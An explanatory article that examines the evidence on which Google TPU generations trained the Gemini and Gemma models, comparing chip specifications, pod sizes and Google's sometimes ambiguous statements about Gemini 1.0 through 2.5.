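# Which Google TPU chips trained the Gemini and Gemma models

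## What does it mean to say that a model was trained on a certain TPU?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs, and rents TPUs to cloud customers. It has two lines of language models, Gemini and Gemma. Gemini models are closed, which means people can use them through Google's products and programming interfaces, but Google doesn't release their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Gemma models are smaller and have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

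Google has introduced eight generations of TPU, some in several versions, and has been inconsistent about disclosing which ones trained which models. Often it provides only one sentence, saying for example that a model was "trained on Trillium", the name of the sixth generation. What readers can conclude from such a sentence depends on which hardware the name refers to and what "trained" covers.

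### Chips, slices and pods

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip loads a model's parameters into a grid of small multipliers and then streams data through it. Each multiplier passes its result directly to the next, so the chip doesn't have to go back to memory during a multiplication. The grid is 128 by 128 in the generations before Trillium and 256 by 256 from Trillium on. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by four Google engineers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), traces TPUs back to May 2016, when Google announced the first one, which was for running finished models. TPU v2, the first for training, followed a year later.

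A large model needs thousands of chips working at once. Google links each chip directly to its neighbours through the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), and a pod is the largest group of chips connected this way. A slice is the part of a pod that one job uses. On v5e and Trillium, each chip has four links, and the pod is a flat grid of 16 by 16, or 256 chips. On v4, v5p and Ironwood (the seventh generation), each chip has six links, and the grid has three dimensions. Google builds this grid from racks of 64 chips, called cubes, and connects the cubes through optical switches. A full v4 pod, also called a SuperPod, has 4,096 chips. The v5p pod has 140 cubes, or 8,960 chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*. The switches let the scheduling software build a slice from cubes anywhere in the pod and replace a cube that fails.

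Data travels between pods over the data-center network, which is much slower than the direct links between chips within a pod. A v5p chip's direct links carry 600 gigabytes per second in each direction, while its share of the data-center network is 50 gigabits per second, or about 6 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth as much. A training run that needs more than one pod therefore has to send as little data as possible between pods, which Google does by giving each pod its own share of the training data.

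Customers who rent TPUs can use only a limited number of chips in one training run. Data Center Frontier's *Google Unveils TPU/GPU Enhancements for Large-Scale Data Center AI Workloads* quotes Google as saying that a run once had to fit in a single slice, which on v4 had at most 3,072 chips. A technique named Multislice then let one job span several slices. On v5p, a customer can now use up to 6,144 chips in one slice and 18,432 with Multislice. We can infer little about Google's own runs from these limits. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports training across multiple pods of 8,960 chips each.

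### What the chips can do

A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it can do per second in a particular number format. The most important format for these models is BF16, a 16-bit format that gives up some precision for a wider range of values. One teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and one exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s.

The figures for v4, v5p and Ironwood in the table below come from Jouppi and colleagues, except for v5p's memory. They list 96 gigabytes for it, but the table uses the 95 gigabytes given in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Their speeds per chip and pod sizes agree with that page and with Google Cloud's *TPU v4*. The figures for v5e and Trillium, whose technical name is v6e, come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and *TPU v6e*.

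| Chip | Year | Peak BF16 speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Memory per chip (gigabytes) | Chips per pod | Pod peak in BF16 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 4,096 | 1.1 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 | 16 | 256 | 0.05 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 95 | 8,960 | 4.1 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 918 | 32 | 256 | 0.23 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 9,216 | 21.3 |

The years are not firm, because Google may date a chip by its first internal use, its announcement or its release to customers. Jouppi and his co-authors date v4 to 2021, but *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) puts it in large-scale production from 2020. The v5e date is that of its preview, which *Google Cloud’s TPU v5e Accelerates the AI Compute War* (Futurum Group) places on 29 August 2023. Trillium became generally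 available on 11 December 2024, when Google vice president Lohmeyer (2024) posted *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*.

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip. For v5p, 8,960 chips at 459 teraFLOP/s each make 4,112,640 teraFLOP/s, or about 4.1 exaFLOP/s. For v5e, the same calculation gives 50.4 petaFLOP/s (thousands of teraFLOP/s), while Google lists 50.63, a negligible difference. A real training run reaches only a fraction of peak speed, so an estimate of its total arithmetic has to account for that fraction, the number of chips and the length of the run.

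A pod is a poor unit for comparing TPU generations because the number of chips in a pod varies. A Trillium chip has twice the peak speed of a v5p chip, but it takes more than seventeen Trillium pods to match the peak speed of one v5p pod. Pod size can vary even within a generation, since Google offers Ironwood in pods of 256 and 9,216 chips.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. Google Cloud advertised the larger Ironwood pod at 42.5 exaFLOP/s and the chip at five times Trillium's peak. Both claims use Ironwood's speed in FP8, an 8-bit format in which it runs twice as fast as in BF16. In BF16, the pod reaches 21.3 exaFLOP/s and the chip is about two and a half times as fast as Trillium.

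### The names of slices

The number at the end of a Google Cloud slice's name counts TensorCores, not chips, on v4 and v5p. TensorCores are the processors that contain the multiplying grids. A TPU chip has one or two of them, and v4 and v5p chips have two, so a slice has half as many chips as the number in its name. The September 2025 edition of Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* gives the example of v5p-32, which has 32 cores and therefore 16 chips. Similarly, v5p-4096 has 2,048 chips. So does v4-4096, which is half of a full v4 pod but could easily be mistaken for a whole one.

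Each v5e or Trillium chip has a single core, so the number in the name is also the number of chips. In Google Cloud, v5litepod-8 means eight v5e chips and v6e-8 means eight Trillium chips.

One of Lohmeyer's charts uses both conventions to compare how well training speeds up as the cluster grows. The starting point is v5p-4096 for one chip and four Trillium pods for the other. According to a note, v5p-n means n/2 chips, so v5p-4096 has 2,048 chips rather than 4,096. The arithmetic supports this, because 2,048 v5p chips at 459 teraFLOP/s each and 1,024 Trillium chips at 918 teraFLOP/s each both total 940,032 teraFLOP/s, which means the comparison starts from equal peak speed.

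### Two chips called v5

"Trained on TPU v5" is ambiguous because Google split the fifth generation into a small, cheap chip, v5e, and a large one, v5p. In late 2023 Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* listed v5e at $1.20 per chip-hour and v5p at $4.20, with the older v4 in between at $3.22. For three and a half times the price of v5e, v5p offers 2.3 times the peak speed and nearly six times the memory. A v5p pod has about eighty times the peak speed of a v5e pod. Assuming the wrong v5 would therefore make an estimate of training compute wrong by more than a factor of two even if the chip count were right, and by far more if the estimate were based on the number of pods.

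The split also affects comparisons with "the prior generation". According to Lohmeyer's post, Trillium has 4.7 times the peak compute per chip of its predecessor. That is correct if the predecessor is v5e (918 divided by 197), but Trillium has exactly twice the peak compute of v5p.

A chip's intended use doesn't establish how Google used it, either. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* classes v5e as a chip for inference (running a finished model). But Google Cloud sells v5e for both training and inference, and *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) lists it with v4 among the chips that trained the first Gemini models. Jouppi and his colleagues describe Trillium in a footnote as "focussed on inference" and leave it out of their history of training machines, although Lohmeyer had announced that Google used it to train Gemini 2.0.

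The newest generation is split further. In April 2026, *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat, 2026) introduced one chip for training (8t) and one for inference (8i), and said that both "can run various workloads". By November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) had added two more systems, for a total of four. Saying that a Gemini model of that period was trained on "eighth-generation TPUs" would therefore not specify which chip was used.

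### Which part of the work

Google trains a language model in stages, which can run on different machines at different times. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. For Gemini, this data includes text, code, images, audio and video. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. For Gemini 2.5, Google fine-tuned the model on example answers, built reward models that score answers, and used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is adjusted according to their scores.

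Serving, the last step, is running the finished model for its users. It is not part of training, but reinforcement learning resembles it because a model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. A chip that Google built mainly for serving can therefore be useful for training too. The Gemini Team put more computing power into reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5 than before.

Distillation trains a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Google used it for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below, and for Nano, the smallest size of the first Gemini. For Gemini 2.5, Google saved storage by keeping an approximation with a limited number of entries instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A distilled model's abilities therefore come from two training runs, its own and the larger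 model's, which may have used different chips.

Lohmeyer's December 2024 statement, "We used Trillium TPUs to train the new Gemini 2.0", establishes that Google used Trillium chips for some of the training, but not how much, because Lohmeyer specified no stage, model size or number of chips. The statement would be true if Google used Trillium for all the training of every Gemini 2.0 model, only for reinforcement learning after pretraining on v5p chips, or only for a small distilled model while it trained the larger ones on other chips.

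Technical reports can be similarly imprecise. The report on the first Gemini says the models were trained on v5e and v4 "depending on their sizes and configuration", a phrase that covers Ultra, Pro and two versions of Nano. *Gemini 2.5* mentions v5p at the start of a passage on training infrastructure, and the software details that follow concern pretraining. The passage on post-training mentions no chip. The natural reading is that v5p was used for pretraining and that the chip used for post-training is unknown.

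### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything the public knows about which chips trained these models comes from Google's own documents, which vary considerably in detail. The most detailed are the technical reports, which describe how Google built and tested a family of models. They include the chip generation, the size of the pods and even the share of running time spent on computation (93.4% for the Gemini 2.5 run). They are less specific about the number of chips. The Gemini Team wrote of "a large fleet" of v4 chips for the largest of the first models and "multiple" v5p pods for 2.5, which is not enough to work out a chip count for either.

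A model card is the short standard document that Google publishes alongside a model. It typically includes a sentence or two about hardware, and the least informative cards contain only the word "TPUs" on the subject.

Announcements are valuable because they are dated and often appear before any technical report, but they are also advertising. Lohmeyer linked Trillium to Gemini 2.0 on the day the chip became generally available to cloud customers, when he had an incentive to make the most impressive claim that was true. That is a reason to read no more into the claim than it states, though not a reason to think it false. Vahdat's November 2026 post is even broader. It lists training and serving Gemini among the uses of TPUs over eight generations, without tying a model to a chip.

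Papers by Google's engineers are the best source on TPU hardware, but their information about the models is often second-hand. For example, Jouppi and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 trained on multiple v5p pods in several data centers. They cite the model's technical report for this and follow its wording closely, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

Google Cloud's product pages are even weaker evidence on this point. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* recommends v5p for training large foundation models, Trillium for training, fine-tuning and large-scale inference, and Ironwood for inference and intensive pretraining. This is advice to customers about what each chip does well, and Google's own teams may have chosen chips for other reasons, such as availability at the time.

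## Which chips trained Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5?

Google trained the largest Gemini 1.0 model on TPU v4 and used v4 again for Gemini 1.5. It also used v5e for some of Gemini 1.0, but hasn't said for which models or stages. Google's own statements indicate that it trained Gemini 1.0 on these older chips, although people often credit v5p, which Google announced on the same day as the model.

### Ultra's "large fleet"

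Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was a cheaper and faster model for general use, and Nano was small enough to run on a phone. According to that day's edition of the technical report, *Gemini*, the Gemini Team trained the models on TPU v5e and v4, "depending on their sizes and configuration", and trained Ultra on "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators across multiple datacenters".

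The size of the fleet is unknown because the team called it a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship model, but gave no chip count for either. Ultra's training run combined SuperPods in more than one data center, so it used at least two SuperPods, or 8,192 chips. Slightly fewer would have been computing at any one time, because the team kept a few 64-chip cubes in each SuperPod free as spares and for maintenance.

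The following week, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Ultra across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but wouldn't disclose the number of locations. Taken literally, that means at least two sites with at least two clusters each. A cluster is probably no smaller than a SuperPod, since the team connected SuperPods over Google's network within clusters as well as between them. That would double the minimum to about 16,000 chips. There is still no maximum, so estimating Ultra's training compute requires a chip count from another source.

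The team also doesn't state how long the run lasted. They expected silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without raising an error, to affect training "every week or two". This suggests that the run lasted longer than a few days, but doesn't show whether it took one month or six.

Pro's pretraining took "a matter of weeks" and used "a fraction of the Ultra's resources". This isn't enough to work out how long Ultra took, because "resources" could mean the number of chips, the time or both. If Pro used a quarter of Ultra's chip-hours, for example, it could have run on a quarter as many chips for the same time, or on the same number of chips for a quarter of the time. If the two models used different chips, their chip-hours aren't directly comparable.

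### Where v5e came in

If Google used only v4 for Ultra, it must have used v5e for Pro, Nano or both. The report doesn't specify which. The word "configuration" makes this harder to infer, because it implies that something besides model size affected the choice of chip, and the report doesn't define it.

Nano is the more likely candidate. It has two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version's weights take up 6.5 gigabytes, which fits in the 16 gigabytes of memory on a single v5e chip. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, but a job can divide that among chips. Google also trained the first Gemma models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on v5e, according to *Gemma* (2024). Google evidently thought v5e suitable for training models of about Nano's size, so it is a reasonable guess that it had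 already used the chip to train Nano.

Even if the guess is right, Google may have used v5e for only part of the training that produced Nano, and v4 for the larger models Nano was distilled from.

There is less evidence about which chip trained Pro. Google published parameter counts only for Nano, so Pro's size is unknown, and a training time of "a matter of weeks" is compatible with either chip.

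DCD suggested that Google didn't use v5e for Ultra because it had too few of the chips. Google had announced v5e only that November, DCD reasoned, and although Google's own teams would have had it earlier, they probably didn't have enough for Ultra. v5e had been in preview since August, but DCD's argument doesn't depend on the date. The design of the pods may have mattered as much. The Gemini Team split the model only among chips in the same SuperPod and gave different SuperPods different data. A v4 SuperPod has 131,072 gigabytes of memory, 32 times the 4,096 gigabytes of a v5e pod, which is a good reason to choose v4 for a very large model even if v5e is plentiful. Google hasn't confirmed either explanation.

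### The Ultra model card and other changes to the report

The latest edition of *Gemini* includes a model card for Ultra. Its hardware entry reads "Training was conducted on TPUv4 and TPUv5e", but the main text still mentions only TPUv4 for Ultra.

The entry may describe the chips used for the whole family rather than for Ultra alone, since the card begins by describing all three sizes. Alternatively, v5e may have contributed to Ultra's post-training. The card covers the post-trained versions of Ultra, and Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), said the company was still refining Ultra through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Google did some of this work on v5e, the main text and the card could both be right, with v4 used for pretraining and v5e added later. The report doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

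The card was probably added after the launch-day edition. In that edition, the first appendix was a comparison of prompting methods, which now comes after the card. The team had also promised, in a footnote, to add more details before Ultra's general release.

The team made two small changes to the description of the hardware in the main text. It added that the v4 chips were "owned by Google" and removed a reference to "external factors such as cosmic rays" as the cause of machine failures. DCD noticed the removal within about a week of the launch and asked Google why it was made.

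None of the changes added a chip count or a running time, and the card lists "Compute Requirements" as "Not reported". Google's own copy of *Gemini*, which has a 2025 copyright notice, has the same wording on the chips, so Google has kept the mention of v5e.

### Why people credit Gemini 1.0 to v5p

Google's posts on 6 December 2023 made it easy to be confused about which chips had trained Gemini. Several of them mentioned both Gemini and TPU v5p, but only some of those named the chips used for training.

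In the main announcement, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google had trained Gemini 1.0 on "Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) v4 and v5e". Two paragraphs later they introduced v5p and used the future tense, writing that it "will accelerate Gemini's development". A photograph of v5p machines in a Google data center comes next, and a reader skimming the page could easily mistake them for the machines that trained Gemini 1.0. Google's *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (2023), a summary from the same day, puts the sentence about training on v4 and v5e immediately before the one announcing v5p.

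Google Cloud was less careful when it announced v5p. It introduced the chip and, later in the same paragraph, wrote that Gemini "was trained on, and is served, using TPUs". That is true, because v4 and v5e are TPUs, but the announcement never named the chips that trained Gemini. A reader who saw only this announcement would naturally think of v5p.

The timing alone doesn't rule v5p out, because the chip was already in use. In the same post, a Salesforce researcher described pretraining the company's models on v5p. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, reported that both had seen language models train twice as fast on v5p as on v4. Dean called this "early-stage usage" and didn't connect it to any particular model. He mentioned Gemini only as an example of the work that TPUs in general made possible.

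The trade press soon turned this into a definite claim. ServeTheHome's *Google TPU v5p AI Chip Launches Alongside Gemini* described v5p as a chip that Google "used to train its biggest public model yet, dubbed Gemini". A looser version of the claim still appears in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey of AI chips, which lists v5p as "used to train Gemini models". That has since become true, but the survey gives no version number, so it could easily mislead someone looking up the first Gemini.

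There is strong evidence that v5p trained neither Gemini 1.0 nor Gemini 1.5. The Gemini 1.0 report names v4 and v5e, and the main announcement agrees and presents v5p as a chip for future Gemini work. *Gemini 2.5* later described the 2.5 models as the first family trained on v5p, which excludes both 1.0 and 1.5. Dean's remark suggests that Google may have run Gemini experiments on v5p in 2023, but those would be separate from training the released models.

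Someone who counted Ultra's pods correctly but took them for v5p pods instead of v4 pods would overstate their combined peak speed by a factor of about 3.7. A v5p chip has 1.7 times the peak speed of a v4 chip, and a v5p pod has more than twice as many chips.

### Gemini 1.5

Google trained the Gemini 1.5 models on multiple 4,096-chip pods of TPU v4, the only chip it named, in various data centers, according to Gradient Flow's *Gemini 1.5 Technical Report*, a newsletter's summary of Google's paper. Google also used this type of pod across several sites for Ultra. The number of pods is again not given, but "multiple" means at least two, or at least 8,192 chips if the runs used whole pods.

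According to Gradient Flow's summary, Google trained both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on TPU v4 chips. Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only some parts of the network process each token. Flash is a smaller, faster model that Google distilled from Pro. The summary is short and comes from an outside publication, so it may have applied to Flash a statement that Google made mainly about Pro. It also describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention which chips Google used for them.

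*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a paper by researchers at Google Research and Google DeepMind, is a second source on the chips that trained Gemini 1.5 Pro. It describes Med-Gemini, a group of medical models that Google made by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on X-rays, CT scans, other medical images and genetic data. The paper reports that Google trained Med-Gemini on large v4 pods in multiple data centers, "Like its predecessor Gemini 1.5 Pro and all other Gemini models".

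### "All other Gemini models"

Taken at face value, the last part of that sentence contradicts the Gemini 1.0 report, in which v5e is one of the two training chips. Both can be true only if every Gemini model did at least some of its training on v4 and some also used v5e. This is possible, since the sentence about Med-Gemini doesn't contain the word "only". But this reading is strained because the Gemini 1.0 report's phrase "depending on their sizes and configuration" suggests that different models used different chips.

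More likely, the researchers adapted a description of Ultra and made it too general. They write next that the setup "significantly scales up from our previous flagship PaLM family". The Gemini Team had described Ultra's fleet almost identically, as "a significant increase in scale over our prior flagship model PaLM-2". The researchers' following sentence, on efficient serving at scale, closely resembles the Gemini Team's one-line description of Ultra. The researchers refer readers to the Gemini reports for details of training.

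Another reason for doubt is that the sentence is about Med-Gemini, whose own training was fine-tuning on about 7 million examples. That is a small job next to pretraining a large model, and it seems unlikely to have required pods in several data centers. The sentence probably describes how Google trained the underlying Gemini model but is worded as if it also applied to the fine-tuning.

Where the Gemini 1.0 report and the medical paper conflict, the report is the better source. The people who trained the models wrote it, Pichai and Hassabis named the same two chips, and Google kept v5e in the copy marked 2025, after the medical paper had appeared. The medical paper is more credible on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it names and which its researchers had worked with directly. It agrees with Gradient Flow about that model, but both probably rely on Google's Gemini 1.5 paper, so their agreement adds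 little evidence.

The paper describes Gemini 1.5 as "a mid-size model", so Google was willing to train models well below the top of its range on v4. Gemini 1.0 Pro's position between Ultra and Nano is therefore a poor reason to assume that Google trained it on v5e.

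## Were Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 trained on Trillium, on v5p, or on both?

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on v5p and trained Gemini 2.0 at least partly on Trillium. It is less clear whether Google also used v5p for Gemini 2.0, because the sentence about v5p in the Gemini 2.5 technical report may not cover the earlier models. More likely than not, Google used another kind of TPU besides Trillium for Gemini 2.0, and v5p is the most likely candidate.

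### What Google and its engineers have stated

Google planned from the start to train Gemini on Trillium. On 14 May 2024, the day Google announced the chip, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Google DeepMind would use it to train and serve future generations of Gemini. In a history of the TPU published that year, Google Cloud wrote that Trillium would "help train our next generation of cutting-edge AI models".

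On 11 December 2024, Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model and made Trillium generally available to customers. Lohmeyer wrote that day, "We used Trillium TPUs to train the new Gemini 2.0", which is the most direct evidence that Trillium was used in the training. Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more guarded in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, where he referred to "custom hardware like Trillium" and wrote that "TPUs powered 100% of Gemini 2.0 training and inference".

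The 100% figure covers TPUs of every generation, so it rules out GPUs but not TPUs older than Trillium. If Google had used only Trillium, Pichai would have had good reason to say so, because in the same sentence he told customers that they could now use the chip themselves. His wording is therefore a weak hint that Google also used other TPUs.

The trade press repeated the stronger claim. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 2.0 Flash, upgraded Trillium TPU generally available* reported the same day that Google had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0, and included Google's performance figures for the chip. This coverage relies on Google's announcements and adds no evidence to them.

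Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated 15 April, doesn't settle the question either, because it lists the hardware only as TPUs and doesn't specify the generation. This is normal for the company's model cards.

The Gemini Team first connected v5p to these models on 17 June 2025, in the original edition of *Gemini 2.5*. They wrote, "This model family is the first to be trained on TPUv5p architecture", and added that the training ran on multiple 8,960-chip v5p pods in multiple data centers. A later edition has the same two sentences, although the team revised other parts of the text. For example, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 69.0% to 74.2%.

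The team must have meant "first" among Gemini families, because Google had already trained Gemma models on v5p before it released Gemini 2.5.

In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues repeated the claim that Gemini 2.5 was trained on v5p, but they did not name a chip for Gemini 2.0. They wrote in a footnote that Trillium "is focussed on inference", although Google had credited the chip with training its flagship model eighteen months earlier.

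### Which models are in "this model family"?

If the Gemini Team meant only Gemini 2.5 by "this model family", the word "first" implies that Google did not train Gemini 2.0 on v5p, which fits well with Lohmeyer's statement about Trillium. If the team also meant Gemini 2.0, it described the whole family as trained on v5p even though Google had publicly credited Gemini 2.0 to Trillium.

The report's own definition favors the wider meaning. Its abstract introduces "the Gemini 2.X model family", which consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite (a cheaper version of Flash), and its introduction also describes the four models as a new family. The passage on training data, just before the one on hardware, covers both 2.0 and 2.5. When the 2.0 Flash card appeared, Google promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release". The report that followed two months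 later covered 2.0 Flash together with the 2.5 models, which suggests that Google counted them as one family.

But the team doesn't always use "family" as they defined it. A page after the abstract, they write of "the Gemini 2.5 family of models" and compare its safety with that of its "2.0 and 1.5 counterparts". Later they call Gemini 2.0 "our first model family trained to natively call tools". So in one document, "family" can mean all the 2.X models, only the 2.5 models or only the 2.0 models. The 2.0 Flash card also describes Gemini 2.0 as a family of its own.

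The rest of the hardware passage seems to be about Gemini 2.5. The team refers to "this training run" and "this run", and a single run can't have produced both generations, because the pretraining data for Gemini 2.0 ends in June 2024 and the data for Gemini 2.5 ends in January 2025, a month after Gemini 2.0 Flash came out. The run was most likely the pretraining of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest of the four models, although the team doesn't name the model.

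The team compares the new training software with that of Gemini 1.5 rather than 2.0, which is weak evidence that 2.0 also used the new software. The team usually uses Gemini 1.5 as its point of comparison, including for programming, long documents and video.

If Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 shared a pretrained model, v5p would have trained both. A commenter on *Gemini 2.5 is the new SOTA*, a blog post about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, wondered whether Google had simply given Gemini 2.0 Pro better post-training. The later technical report makes that unlikely. Gemini 2.5 used newer data, and the Gemini Team also credits changes in its architecture and training methods with a large improvement "straight out of pre-training". Google could still have started from the older model's weights and continued pretraining on new data, but nothing in the report suggests it.

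Even on the wider meaning, Google's statements don't strictly contradict each other. A family of four models can be called the first trained on v5p even if only two of the four used it, and Lohmeyer never wrote that Google used only Trillium. The statements conflict only in what a reader would naturally take them to mean.

### Could Google have used only Trillium for 2.0 and only v5p for 2.5?

This is the simplest account. It assumes that Lohmeyer's statement is true and that "first" has its ordinary meaning. It is also consistent with Jouppi and his colleagues, who connect v5p with Gemini 2.5 and no other Gemini model.

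It means that Google trained the older models on the newer chip, which looks odd but isn't a serious objection. Google had good reason to prefer v5p for a very large model, because a v5p pod has 35 times as many chips as a Trillium pod and about 104 times as much memory.

The timing is a bigger problem. The pretraining data for Gemini 2.0 runs to June 2024, so pretraining can't have ended before then. In the same post as Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote that they had been sharing early versions of Gemini 2.0 for the past month, so a working model existed by about mid-November. Much of the pretraining probably took place between June and November 2024. Google Cloud opened Trillium to customers in preview only towards the end of that period. Google's own teams get chips earlier, but they would still have had far more v5p chips than Trillium chips for most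 of those months.

If Google trained Gemini 2.0 without v5p, then it released no Gemini model trained on v5p for more than a year after announcing the chip. That would be surprising, since Pichai and Hassabis introduced v5p in December 2023 as the chip that would speed up Gemini's development. But it is possible, because Google could have used its v5p chips for experiments, Gemma, cloud customers and the early stages of Gemini 2.5.

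### The case for mixed hardware

The best evidence that Google mixed chips in the 2.0 generation comes from two robotics models that Google DeepMind built on Gemini 2.0. *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie, Alayrac and colleagues, March 2025) describes Gemini Robotics-ER, which has a better understanding of physical space, and Gemini Robotics, which controls a robot's movements directly. Their model card, in an appendix, lists the hardware as "TPU v4, v5p and v6e" (v6e is Trillium). Three months later, the Gemini Team called its Gemini 2.5 family the first trained on v5p.

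The card probably covers only the extra training that turned Gemini 2.0 into a robotics model. It lists the training data as images, text, and robot sensor and action data, whereas the pretraining data for Gemini 2.0 Flash also included code, audio and video. The card's list of chips presumably has the same scope, so it may not include the chips that trained Gemini 2.0 itself.

On that interpretation, the card shows that a Google DeepMind team working from Gemini 2.0 spread its work across three generations of TPU. This makes it more plausible that the Gemini Team had done something similar a few months earlier, when Trillium was scarcer. The card also confirms that Google DeepMind trained models on Trillium, which independently supports Lohmeyer's claim.

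One possibility is that Google divided the work on Gemini 2.0 by stage, with pretraining on v5p and reinforcement learning on Trillium. Lohmeyer's statement that Google used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0 would then be true, and the engineers could still describe the chip as focused on inference, because reinforcement learning resembles inference. Google was also doing more reinforcement learning. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the company launched Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in the same month that Lohmeyer's post appeared.

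The split could also be by model size. On 11 December 2024 Google released only an experimental version of 2.0 Flash and promised more sizes for January, so Lohmeyer may have been thinking mainly of Flash. A fast, relatively cheap model suits Trillium's small pods better than a very large one does, and Google could have trained the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro on v5p at the same time.

A division by size doesn't explain the sentence in *Gemini 2.5* as well, because the team's list of 2.X models includes 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but not 2.0 Pro. If Google trained both of these smaller models on Trillium, only the 2.5 models on the list have a direct connection to v5p. 2.0 Flash might have an indirect one if Google distilled it from a larger model trained on v5p. The team confirms that it distilled the smaller models in the 1.5 and 2.5 series but doesn't mention the 2.0 series in that sentence.

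The other chip could have been v4 instead of v5p. Google trained Gemini 1.5 on v4 and was still using v4 for the robotics models in 2025, so it could have pretrained Gemini 2.0 on v4 and moved to Trillium for later stages. That would fit Pichai's phrase "custom hardware like Trillium" and would make Gemini 2.5 the first family trained on v5p in the narrow sense. V4 seems less likely than v5p, which was faster, had three times the memory per chip and had been available for a year, but no document rules it out.

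### Was the Trillium claim just marketing?

Lohmeyer was selling Trillium, and the engineers' description of the chip seems to weaken his account. Google may not have used Trillium for any significant part of Gemini 2.0's training.

The engineers' footnote is weaker evidence against training on Trillium than it looks. Jouppi and colleagues wrote it to explain why a history of training supercomputers skips a generation, not to list everything Trillium had done. Elsewhere in the paper they call v1 and v4 lite simply "TPUs for inference", an unqualified label they could have given Trillium too. Their table of training machines also omits v5e, which Google certainly used to train Gemini 1.0, so a chip's absence from the table is weak evidence that it didn't train a Gemini model.

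The engineers probably omitted Trillium mainly because they were interested in very large pods. They describe jobs of about 2,000 chips as popular at Google, and a Trillium pod is far too small to hold one.

Lohmeyer's claim is unlikely to be outright false. Google had said seven months earlier that it intended to train Gemini on Trillium, Pichai linked the chip to Gemini 2.0 on the same day as Lohmeyer, and the robotics team later listed it as training hardware. It is harder to rule out that the claim was exaggerated, because Google has never published what share of the computing ran on Trillium.

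### What the evidence supports

Google's use of Trillium for some of Gemini 2.0's training is well supported by one explicit statement and several that agree with it. Google probably used other TPUs too. Pichai's wording, the short time available to train on a new chip, and the robotics card all suggest this, though each is weak evidence alone. The best candidate for the other chip is v5p, because it was fast and plentiful at the right time and because the Gemini Team included two 2.0 models in the family it described as trained on v5p. These documents don't rule out the simpler account, in which Google trained 2.0 on Trillium and 2.5 on v5p.

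Google could settle most of this by naming the chip that pretrained Gemini 2.0 Flash. If it was v5p, the wider meaning of "this model family" is correct, and Trillium contributed to post-training or to other models. If it was Trillium, Lohmeyer's statement can be taken at face value. If it was v4, both v5p and Trillium have received too much credit for Gemini 2.0. Outsiders would also need the chip-hours on each generation, broken down by model and stage, to judge whether the marketing exaggerated. The robotics card settles little because it lists the chips without saying how much each was used.

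The evidence that Gemini 2.5 was pretrained on v5p is much firmer, because the people who trained the models named the chip and described the run. It is unclear whether Trillium was also used. Google had Trillium in general use by early 2025, and it would have been a sensible choice for reinforcement learning, but Google has not said that it used the chip for that.

### Trillium's large numbers are not Gemini's

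Lohmeyer's post gives several chip counts, but none is the number of chips that trained Gemini 2.0. They are easy to misread because the passage on scaling opens with a sentence about "large models like Gemini 2.0" and then gives test results for GPT-3 175B, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Further tests used Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta.

| Trillium chips | Pods | What the number describes | Model |
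|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 12 | Test with 99% scaling efficiency | GPT-3 175B |
| 6,144 | 24 | Test with 94% scaling efficiency | GPT-3 175B |
| 9,216 | 36 | Test with 99% scaling efficiency | Llama-2-70B |
| Over 100,000 | About 390 | Capacity of one data-center network | None |

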